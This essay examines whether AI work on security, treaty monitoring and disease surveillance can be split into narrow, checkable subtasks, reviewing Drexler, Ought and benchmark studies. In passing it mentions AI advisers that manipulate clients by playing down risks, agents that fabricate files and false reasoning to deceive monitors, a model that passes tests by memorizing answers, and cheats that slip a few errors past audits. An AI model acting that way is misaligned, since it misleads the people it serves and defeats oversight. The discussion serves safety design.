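# Splitting governance and defense work into narrow, checkable AI tasks

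## What is proposed, and why

Much of the work that protects a society from catastrophe consists of reading, searching, comparing and estimating. Inspectors compare a government's declarations with satellite images, engineers look for errors in software before attackers find them, and epidemiologists search hospital reports for the first signs of a new disease. Some writers on AI safety hope that AI systems could do much of this work and so make the world safer before anyone has learned how to trust a powerful general-purpose AI agent.

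An AI system strong enough to run a country's cyber defense from end to end would be hard to trust. It would have to model its opponents, make plans, have access to critical networks and act faster than people can follow. If its goals differed from those of its operators, the same abilities and access would make it dangerous. Weakening the system enough to prevent that kind of harm would probably leave it unable to run the defense.

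Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from advanced AI, argued in his essay "AGI Ruin" that there is no "pivotal weak act" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). People had looked for such an act, which would use an AI weak enough to be safe but powerful enough to stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and which would be impossible without AI. Yudkowsky's claim is sweeping and hard to prove, and it concerns a single decisive act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the passage and endorses it, but prefers a process spread over many actors. It argues that one lab planning to do everything alone would create a more dangerous dynamic between labs and militaries.

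### The idea in outline

Decomposition means cutting a task into subtasks that different workers can do separately, and then combining the results. For example, a treaty might cap the number of missile launchers a country may keep. A coordinator, either a person, an ordinary program or an AI system, could split up the monitoring. An image-recognition system would mark everything in a satellite photograph that looks like a launcher, a simple program would match the marks against the country's declared sites, and a language model would translate the country's procurement notices.

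Each of these jobs is a subtask with a stated input, a stated output, and limits on time and resources. Each is also self-contained, so a worker can mark launchers without knowing that the work concerns a treaty. Analysts recheck the marked photographs, and a second translator checks a sample of the notices. People then decide whether to accuse the other side of cheating.

No part of this chain has to be both powerful and trusted. The image system can be excellent at its task without making plans, having network access or playing a role in deciding on the accusation. If it fails or someone has tampered with it, the result is a wrong or missing mark on a photograph that a person can inspect.

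The coordinator cannot hand out all of the work this way. The remainder is the work that cannot be split into self-contained, checkable subtasks. In the launcher case, it includes deciding what counts as a launcher where the treaty is vague, guessing where a clever government would hide one, and choosing how to respond to a violation.

Checking also takes work, and the amount grows quickly when the task is to find something rare. The base rate is how often the thing sought (a violation, an outbreak, a real flaw) occurs among the cases examined. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose that 100 photographs in a million show a hidden launcher, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. Analysts then have to go through 100 real finds and 9,999 false alarms. About 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the false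 alarm rate is only 1 percent.

### Narrow, non-agentic, checkable

Discussions of limited AI systems often slide between three properties, as though a system with one of them had them all.

A narrow system can do only one kind of task. Self-driving car software is narrow, but it is also agentic, because it pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Its work is hard to check because a trip without a crash shows very little about how the car would handle a rare emergency.

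A non-agentic system returns an answer, an estimate or a label and takes no actions of its own, but it isn't necessarily narrow or checkable. For example, someone might ask a large language model how likely a rival government is to honor an arms treaty ten years from now. The model only returns a probability, but it isn't narrow, because it can also write poems and computer code. Nobody can check its answer without waiting ten years.

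A subtask is checkable if judging its result right or wrong takes fewer resources and is more reliable than producing that result. This is a property of the subtask, so the system that does it can still be general and agentic. For example, a general model might work on its own for a day, running tools and choosing its next steps, to write a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A small piece of software can verify the proof. That verification covers only the program, not what the agent did to other machines during the day or whether the specification was right.

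The word "narrow" can also mislead, because a general model that an operator assigns to only one kind of task is still a general model. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used translation to show that a bounded task can draw on broad knowledge. Translating a document has a clear end, but a translator does it better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Drexler argued that developers who optimize such a system for quality and efficiency will focus all that knowledge on translating. That may be right, but the safety then comes from the assignment and the training, and the system still has the knowledge if somebody changes the assignment.

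Nor does a system become harmless because it only gives advice. Advice affects the world through the people who follow it, and Drexler concedes that the line between an adviser and an agent can blur for this reason. His remedy turns on what exactly the developers reward. Let V(a) be the value of the outcome if a client follows advice a, V₀ the value if the client ignores it, and p(a) the probability that the client follows it. A developer who rewards a system for actual results rewards

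p(a) · V(a) + (1 − p(a)) · V₀.

The system can raise this sum by finding better advice. Whenever V(a) is larger than V₀, it can also raise the sum by increasing p(a), for instance by playing down the drawbacks and risks. Drexler would reward V(a) alone, the result if the client follows the advice. The reward then no longer depends on the probability p(a), so the system gains nothing from manipulation. He adds that competition may undo this remedy, because the most popular advisers may be the ones whose advice is most appealing. The remedy also requires someone to estimate V(a) for advice that nobody took, and making that estimate is most of the problem on a question of war or peace.

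### From AI services to open agencies

Drexler circulated the documents behind his report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to AI safety debates that centered on a single superintelligent agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He proposed an alternative, "comprehensive AI services", in which AI would grow as a collection of services, including one that develops new services. Each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

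The safety argument depends on these bounds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Drexler replied that the argument applies to goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. Seizing a power station would not help a service finish a bridge design by Friday on a fixed budget. Off-task activity would waste time and budget, so developers who select for efficiency will select against it.

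His detailed example is engineering design. One component turns a client's wishes into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into technical specifications, consulting the client along the way. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. People examine the proposals before anyone builds anything. No component is tasked with rewriting itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world.

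Drexler separated tactics from strategy. He expected competition to push control toward machines where speed gives an advantage, as in missile defense or financial trading. Strategy moves slowly enough for people to decide, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. But much of defense is tactical, and people cannot deliberate over each response to a network attack that moves at machine speed. Drexler's answer is that people can approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, which requires them to foresee, at least roughly, what they are approving.

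The report also applies the services idea to security. AI systems would compete at designing attacks and defenses, and people would put the best defenses in place before dangerous agents appeared. There would also be enough surveillance to put an upper limit on what untrusted actors could physically do. This plan would not depend on solving the problem of giving a superintelligent agent the right goals. Drexler offered it as an abstract sketch and did not specify how to get there.

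In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, but that one large language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the services picture fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and instructions. But he granted that general agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed, and that somebody would likely build them.

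*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services) explains the change through costs, using made-up numbers. If developers must spend $1 trillion to automate each task from scratch, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs another $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. Developers will therefore adapt a few large models, and flaws in a base model may carry over to every system adapted from it. This matters a good deal for decomposition, because a checker is of little use if it has the same blind spots as the system it checks. The essay also argues that a few developers would be easier to control than many, and its guess is that the two effects roughly cancel.

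Drexler's later "open agency" model allows for general systems from the start. In an open agency, some models propose plans, and others criticize and compare them. People steer, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen steps within schedules and budgets while monitors watch the results. Drexler describes these as roles and writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a large general model may fill any or all of them. He recommends the arrangement for long projects that require many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but would leave driving to a single agent.

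This step removed one of the proposal's original supports. In 2019 a reader could still expect safety to come from using many systems that each lacked the ability to do much harm. In an open agency the systems may have that ability, so safety has to come from limits on each assignment, plans that others can read, and critics who are really independent. Drexler accepts this. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of essays, he describes a dilemma between limiting what AI can do and relying on alignment, which means AI systems having the goals their makers intended. He holds that the right structure removes the need to choose, so that safety tools can be as capable as the systems they secure.

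Drexler's main support is an analogy with human institutions. Planners, managers, work crews and auditors can send a spacecraft to the Moon although none of them understands the whole project. The analogy has some force, but auditors are useful partly because they are different people from those they audit, with different interests, and two copies of one model may not differ in that way. Drexler would train the models differently, give them opposing roles and restrict their communication. He reports no experiments testing whether this is enough. Related research on "factored cognition" tests the more basic question of whether workers who each see a fragment of a hard problem can solve it together. Commercial pressure may also push developers to merge the separate roles into one agent.

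### What to build

Drexler's essays describe an architecture more than specific products. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, lists such products. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| Cluster | Examples | What the tools are for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions | Seeing challenges early and judging them well |
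| Coordination-enabling | Negotiation aids, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Reaching agreements and trusting that others keep them |
| Risk-targeted | Automated AI safety research, information security, detection of dangerous pathogens | Reducing one particular danger |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to develop the listed tools faster, because when AI advances quickly, a few months may determine whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous capability it is meant to counter. A group can usually build a useful tool without anyone else's consent, while delaying a harmful one may require wide agreement. They do not argue for narrow systems or for splitting work into small pieces.

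Forethought comes close to recommending decomposition in its advice on which tasks to automate first. These tasks should come up often enough to be worth automating, be feasible for AI, and be "self-contained, with clear inputs and outputs". Screening orders for synthetic DNA fits that description well, but negotiation between rival states does not. Forethought also raises the possibility of AI systems with the power to enforce parts of a treaty, which would do much more than return an answer for people to check. It also warns that coordination tools could help a small group gain power and keep it.

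### Four kinds of work

Four kinds of work give the proposal a fair trial, three of them close to entries on that list:

- In software security, AI systems search code for flaws that an attacker could use, and write repairs.
- In treaty monitoring, they help analysts compare what states declare with what images, sensors and records show.
- In disease surveillance, they look for early signs of an outbreak in clinic reports, laboratory results and genetic sequences.
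- In policy analysis, they gather evidence on a public problem and estimate what each available measure would do.

It is much easier to tell good work from bad in some of the four than in others. An engineer can check whether a known attack still works against repaired software, but a government that adopts one policy never finds out exactly what a different one would have done.

Two questions apply to each kind of work. Can a coordinator split it into self-contained, checkable subtasks without losing what made the whole worth doing? And does the work left over decide the outcome? Even when the split succeeds, the outcome may depend on the work left over. For example, AI systems might correctly repair every flaw in the software that hospitals use, and test each repair, but the hospitals might still be open to attack because nobody had the authority, money or nerve to shut the machines down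 and install the repairs. Critics of decomposition expect this to be the usual case.

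## How a task is split, and what splitting costs

A task splits well when its parts depend little on one another. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called a system "nearly decomposable" if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not absent. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer one the other parts affect it only through a few overall quantities, much as the rest of the economy affects a bakery mainly through prices and orders.

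When subtasks are only weakly linked, a coordinator can replace the links with a few written facts. For example, an analyst can mark the missile launchers in one satellite photograph without seeing the next. A mobile launcher may drive from one site to another and appear in both photographs, but if each mark includes a time and place, whoever adds up the marks can spot most of the double counting.

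Drafting the treaty is harder to split because nobody can settle one clause without knowing how the others will come out. One side may accept a looser limit on launchers only in return for tighter inspections, and the other may accept tighter inspections only if certain bases are exempt. A coordinator could still hand the clauses to separate drafters, but the results wouldn't fit together, and reconciling them would be most of the original job.

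Splitting a task more finely also creates more pairs of parts that could be linked without anyone noticing. A task with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parts make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. Further splitting is worthwhile only as long as the coordinator can safely ignore nearly all of those pairs.

### Factored cognition

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people or AI systems can solve hard intellectual problems by repeatedly breaking them into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original problem. Factories have split physical work for centuries, but it is less clear that people can split thinking in the same way.

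*Factored Cognition*, the introduction to a project by the research nonprofit Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts and do some calculations, but can't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose this person can delegate to 100 copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants as well, there are 10,100 helpers in two layers, and more layers can be added the same way. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of helpers could and couldn't solve.

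In a 2018 talk, Ought described how the tree would run in practice. Each worker receives a question and can answer it, write notes or ask subquestions. The subquestions go to other workers, who see nothing else. Every question comes with a budget that the worker divides among the subquestions, which keeps the tree from growing forever. A question may also contain pointers to longer material, which a worker can open when needed. Without pointers, a question about why a character in a novel crashed the car would have to include the whole novel.

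Ought wanted people to think this way for two reasons. First, a machine learning system can learn to imitate small, explicit steps, but a week of silent reasoning leaves almost nothing to imitate. Second, others can inspect the recorded reasoning, and a bad conclusion would have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. Ought called this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

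Workers in such a tree can carry out any computation, because they can follow a program one instruction at a time. If the tree fails on a problem, the workers must have been unable to find the right procedure with only a few minutes each and no view of the whole problem. The main difficulty is therefore in choosing the subtasks.

Ought's example of a task that is hard to split is a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has developed an intuition for the concepts by solving many easier problems. A crowd of workers with 15 minutes each would need that intuition written down, and Ought wasn't sure how to do that. An analyst who has followed one country's weapons program for twenty years probably has a lot of similar knowledge.

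Ought suggested also using the tree of workers to decide how to split the problem. A worker can first ask which approach to take, then ask what happens when someone takes it. This helps only if choosing an approach can itself be split into smaller problems.

### A relay of programmers

Between September and November 2018, Ought tried a rough version of the idea with people. It used puzzles from Project Euler, a website that posts mathematical problems and automatically checks the final answers. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Solving a puzzle takes some mathematical insight and a working program, and Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes. In the experiment, players worked in a relay. Each had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

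The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. But they spread that time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so some chains may have failed because too few people joined them. Ought had no proper comparison group of solo players, and the relay players had little practice. Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone.

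I think how the chains failed matters more than how many failed. The longest chain had 41 players, whose turns add up to almost seven hours. An early player wrote a line of code that set one value incorrectly, and the line was still there when the last player finished. The program had grown too large for anyone to understand and debug in a ten-minute turn, so player after player built on the mistake.

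One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That subtask is self-contained and checkable, because anyone can run the test on 91 and 97 to see whether it gets both right. The faulty line was never part of a subtask with its own check. The players could find out from Project Euler that their final answer was wrong, but not where the error was.

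The relay is therefore better evidence about handing over unfinished work than about splitting up a task. In Ought's later software, each worker answered a separate branch of a tree of questions, and its later experiments were on checking arguments piece by piece.

### Does everything split?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people could have predicted the result of the relay. He was criticizing plans to align AI systems by splitting up the work of thinking. Such a plan requires people to split every problem, then every subproblem, and so on. If there is even one that people cannot split without missing a crucial consideration, the plan fails.

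Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets split up production well, but he doubts that most intellectual work has anything similar. For instance, a business owner may know what a contract should achieve but know no law, while the lawyer knows the law but not the business. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than those two together. Businesses have had this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, and still have no good general solution.

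Others in the debate had similar experiences. One, who had served on many engineering teams, recalled that the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explained things to each other. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

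How serious this objection is depends on what the plan has to achieve. Wentworth was criticizing plans to solve the alignment problem itself by splitting it up, and those plans can't leave out the hard parts. A government that uses AI to translate procurement notices can stop splitting the job where splitting no longer works and give the rest to people.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, questioned whether evidence from human institutions applies to AI at all. Economists generally explain inefficiency in firms and markets by assuming that the participants want different things. A manager might claim credit for someone else's work, or a seller might hide a defect. If everyone in these models had the same goal, most of the inefficiency would disappear. Copies of one AI system might have the same goal.

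Wentworth answered that a lot of the trouble comes from missing information. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared household whose members spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what each of them could safely do. They trusted one another, but nobody knew how much a given outing was worth to somebody else. They eventually put a price on infection risk, and most of the negotiating stopped.

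Wentworth also pointed to a selection effect that can occur without bad intentions. In a very large tree, some worker will occasionally ignore the question and send up an urgent, persuasive message. Workers higher up pass on whatever impresses them, so the most persuasive messages reach the top, whether or not they are true.

Wentworth accepted that copies have another advantage. A human organization has to train every new member in its procedures, but developers who work out a good procedure for one copy can use it for all of them. He wanted people to test how much difference this makes.

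Wei Dai's reply convinces me that human bureaucracies are not conclusive evidence of how well splitting tasks can work. He did not claim much more than that, and he remained skeptical of the overall plan for other reasons. But copies with the same goals are also likely to make the same mistakes, and the main method for correcting errors in long chains of subtasks depends on the copies making different mistakes.

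### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose a task has s steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is p^s. With p = 0.99 and s = 1,000, that is about 0.004 percent, or one run in 23,000.

Splitting the task into a thousand subtasks does not change this number, since every step still has to be right, but it lets the coordinator correct errors one step at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) calculate how much that helps if the coordinator uses voting, giving the model the same step repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. For simplicity, they assume that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

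The formula for one step follows from a short argument. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Now swap all the right and wrong votes. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, which makes its chance of winning

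1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With one step per subtask, the chance of completing all s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For k = 1, when the first vote decides, this is just p^s again. Higher values of k give these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no error in 1,000 steps, p = 0.99 | Chance of getting one step right, p = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 31% |
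| 3 | 99.9% | 23% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 12% |

In the middle column, voting takes few extra calls for the reliability it adds. With k = 3, each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the thousand steps take about 3,060 model calls instead of 1,000. Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead, because the necessary k grows with the logarithm of s. For a million steps at the same accuracy, k = 4 gives a success rate of about 99 percent.

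The pieces have to be small, though. If each worker did all thousand steps and the coordinator then held a vote on the complete results, only one result in 23,000 would be right. The coordinator would need tens of thousands of full runs to see the right result even a few times. In general, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each subtask.

The last column shows where voting stops working. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent, voting with k = 3 picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time. A larger k lowers that figure further, because the more common answer, here the wrong one, becomes more certain to win. If the wrong votes were scattered over many different answers, 40 percent could still be enough, because voting requires only that no single wrong answer be more common than the right one.

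One such bad step among a thousand lowers the whole task's chance of success from 99.9 percent to about 23 percent, even though the other 999 steps are as reliable as before. Wentworth's objection has the same structure.

The coordinator may not notice the bad step either. If the model is wrong on a step 95 percent of the time, the vote is as quick and lopsided as if the model were right 95 percent of the time. Telling these cases apart requires a check that does not rely on the model's votes.

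### A million steps, with the plan supplied

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the Cognizant AI Lab, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Earlier experiments found that leading language models working alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but that their success rate drops sharply beyond that. The Cognizant team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3 and a separate call for every vote on every move. The system completed all the moves without error.

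The result is impressive, but the researchers decided in advance that each step would be one move of one disk, and they wrote the solution method into every prompt. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Each agent received this rule, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

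The run therefore shows that a small model with voting can apply a simple rule a million times. It doesn't show that a model can discover the rule or split a problem nobody has split before. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights" from "execution", say they tested only execution, and leave open whether some important problems have no usable split, or none that can be found. Ought had identified the same difficulty seven years earlier.

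A preliminary experiment began to address the harder question of how to split a task. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system was always right when multiplying two five-digit numbers, and it was right about 95 percent of the time with six digits. This is encouraging, but multiplication already has well-known methods for splitting it up, which are taught in schools.

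The Hanoi run also shows that the assumption of independent errors can fail. In a trial beforehand, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, it got some steps wrong repeatedly. The error rate also rose from roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10 when an answer ran past about 700 tokens (words or parts of words). The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted and asked the model again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which the first two votes on a step were both wrong.

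Even so, one step needed 18 votes. In two sample wrong answers from that step, the model read a stack of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The researchers found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the others.

These results come from a puzzle in which every step is nearly the same and the strategy determines the right answer to each, so the team could measure p on a sample before paying for the full run. Someone splitting up a security agency's work will have many kinds of steps and won't know the right answers to most of them.

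The researchers also think tiny steps are safer, because an agent that sees only one step has little influence, is easy to audit, and has little chance to conspire with others. This is plausible, though they did not test it. But such an agent also can't notice when the whole plan is mistaken.

### When a team does better than one worker

In most real work, agents have to gather information as they go and share what they find. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared single agents with teams on this kind of work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They extended the study in 2026 to cover 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organizing the work.

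They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs. A centralized team has a coordinator that hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives the change in success rate relative to the single agent, averaged over the models.

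| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all six sets, the teams' average gain was about zero. The two most extreme results fit Simon's idea closely. To analyze a company, one agent can read news about the company and its regulation, another can read its official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Each can work independently until the coordinator combines their findings. Centralized teams raised the success rate on this work from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

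In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to craft an object, and each action depends on the one before. A single agent typically looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up the budget.

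The 70 percent loss overstates the harm of splitting because it comes from independent teams, in which nobody compared the agents' outputs. Centralized teams still lost about half of the single agent's success rate on the same tasks. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage. A government that cared more about safety than cost could give each worker a full budget, but we can't tell from the study how such a team would do.

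Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from logs of the runs, of how much extra work arises when coordination between agents breaks down. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent already fails more than half the time. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The comparison still favors a central check, but by much less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

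Their best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. Once the single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents tends to lower the success rate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use decomposition for safety, because as models improve, they will pass that mark on more tasks, and splitting those tasks will tend to make the results worse. The coordinator will then need a different reason to split, such as preventing any one system from having dangerous access, and will have to accept some loss of quality.

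Splitting a task takes more tokens even when one model does all the work. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model, to break a problem down. In the method that used the fewest tokens, the model reasons step by step within a single answer. In the most elaborate, it plans the subtasks and their dependencies, then carries them out in separate calls. The elaborate method had the highest average score, 69.4 against 65.7 for reasoning in one answer, but it used about four times as many tokens as the single-answer methods. A simpler planning method used ten times as many on one writing task.

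The gain also depended on the kind of task. When the model had to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions, the elaborate method raised the score from 49.6 to 64.3. The trivia questions are unrelated, so they are easy to split. On competition mathematics, where each line depends on the one before it, the score fell from 50.1 to 48.0.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the size of the model that planned the subtasks and of the model that carried them out. Using a larger model to carry out the subtasks improved the mathematics results much more than using a larger planner. This suggests that a clever coordinator may not be able to get good work out of workers that are safe because they are weak. Weak workers were enough for the Towers of Hanoi because the researchers had made every step trivial. All the models in Liu's tests are small and now dated, so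 the exact ratios probably won't hold for current ones.

### Will it split?

A coordinator can learn a lot about a proposed split from a small trial, before building anything around it. These are the questions I would want the trial to answer:

1. **Can a stranger do the piece from its written instructions?** Give it to a person or model that has not seen the rest of the task, and count how often the stranger needs to ask about the rest.
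2. **Do finished pieces change the instructions for other pieces?** If they often do, the pieces belong together.
3. **On the hardest pieces, is the right answer more common than any single wrong one?** A high average can hide a few pieces that fail nearly every time, so the trial needs difficult cases with known answers.
4. **Can someone find an error in one piece without redoing the whole task?** If not, later workers will build on the error, as the programmers in the relay did.
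5. **How well does a single worker do the whole task?** If the answer is "quite well", splitting will probably lower the quality, and the coordinator should be able to say what it gains in exchange.

Marking launchers in photographs would probably do well in such a trial, but guessing where a clever government would hide one would do badly. A good guess depends on everything else the analysts have found, and they have few known answers to test it against.

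## How a finished piece is checked

The coordinator has to decide which finished pieces to accept. There are six common ways to check a piece, and some give a much stronger guarantee than others. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What it can miss | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-checked proof | The result meets its written specification in every case | Mistakes in the specification | Writing the specification and finding the proof; checking it is cheap |
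| Running tests | The result works on the cases in the tests | All other cases, and mistakes in the tests | Writing good tests; running them is cheap |
| Comparison with known answers | The worker is usually right on similar cases | Unusual cases, and workers who have seen the answers | Expert time to establish the answers |
| Independent repetition | Several workers reached the same result | Errors that the workers share | A full run for each repetition |
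| Random audit | Errors in the whole batch are probably below some level | Rare errors | A careful look at each sampled piece |
| Expert judgment | A qualified person found the result convincing | Errors that the expert also makes | Time from people who have little of it |

Random audit doesn't quite fit this ranking because it measures a whole batch, and someone still has to judge each sampled piece by one of the other methods.

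Proof comes first because it covers every case, including the ones nobody thought of. But most governance work consists of prose, photographs and records, which somebody has to turn into logical statements before a machine can check them. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts simple facts from an AI agent's work, and a solver, a program that applies logic mechanically, works out whether those facts add up to deception. The system was right more than 90 percent of the time, even when the model extracting the facts had 7 billion parameters and the agent had 72 billion. Language models that judged the agents directly did worse as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. The solver's logic is reliable, but the result is not a proof because the facts still come from a language model.

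A coordinator can check a worker's accuracy by mixing solved cases in with the unsolved ones. For example, some of the satellite photographs could show sites where analysts already know the position of every launcher. The worker's score on those photographs is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest only if the worker can't tell which ones they are.

### When the test is wrong

Tests rank near the top, but the people who write them make mistakes. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. The fix passes if certain tests that used to fail now succeed and the other tests still succeed. Before the set came out in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

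OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the problems, which one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. This time at least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required a detail that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a good repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

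The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to check, which were ones its model found hard. Even if all the others were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, were flawed. A perfect programmer with no luck and no inside knowledge might therefore have scored only about 84 percent, slightly above the 80.9 percent that the best models had already reached.

Any check that relies on hidden tests or known answers gets weaker once the answers are public. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem texts from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

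OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3 came from broken tasks, where a pass means little.

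In some of the broken tasks the tests were too weak, so incomplete repairs passed. For defensive work this is worse than an overly strict test, which wastes good work, because a weak test can leave a vulnerability in a system that everyone believes is fixed. AI auditors were also less likely to notice weak tests. Human engineers named them as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in a review by AI agents where a researcher made the final call.

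Both benchmarks reused tests that programmers wrote to confirm one particular change. A coordinator who writes tests for the subtask itself should be able to do better, but it will take work, since three reviewers per problem were not enough to catch these flaws.

### How much to inspect

Suppose a coordinator has thousands of finished pieces and can afford to inspect a few hundred. If a share e of the pieces is wrong and an auditor inspects n of them at random, the chance of missing every error is

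(1 − e)^n.

If 1 percent of the pieces are wrong, an auditor who inspects 300 has about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors. If only one piece in 1,000 is wrong, that chance rises to 74 percent, and the auditor would have to inspect about 3,000 pieces to lower it to 5 percent. In general, an auditor needs to inspect roughly 3/e pieces to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, where e is the fraction of pieces that are wrong.

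The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, the effect is the same as if errors were half as common. In the example with a 1 percent error rate and 300 inspections, the chance of finding no errors rises from 5 to 22 percent.

Random audits catch carelessness better than cheating. A careless worker leaves errors throughout the batch, but a cheat may need only one bad piece. If that piece is hidden among 10,000, an auditor who inspects 300 has a 3 percent chance of finding it.

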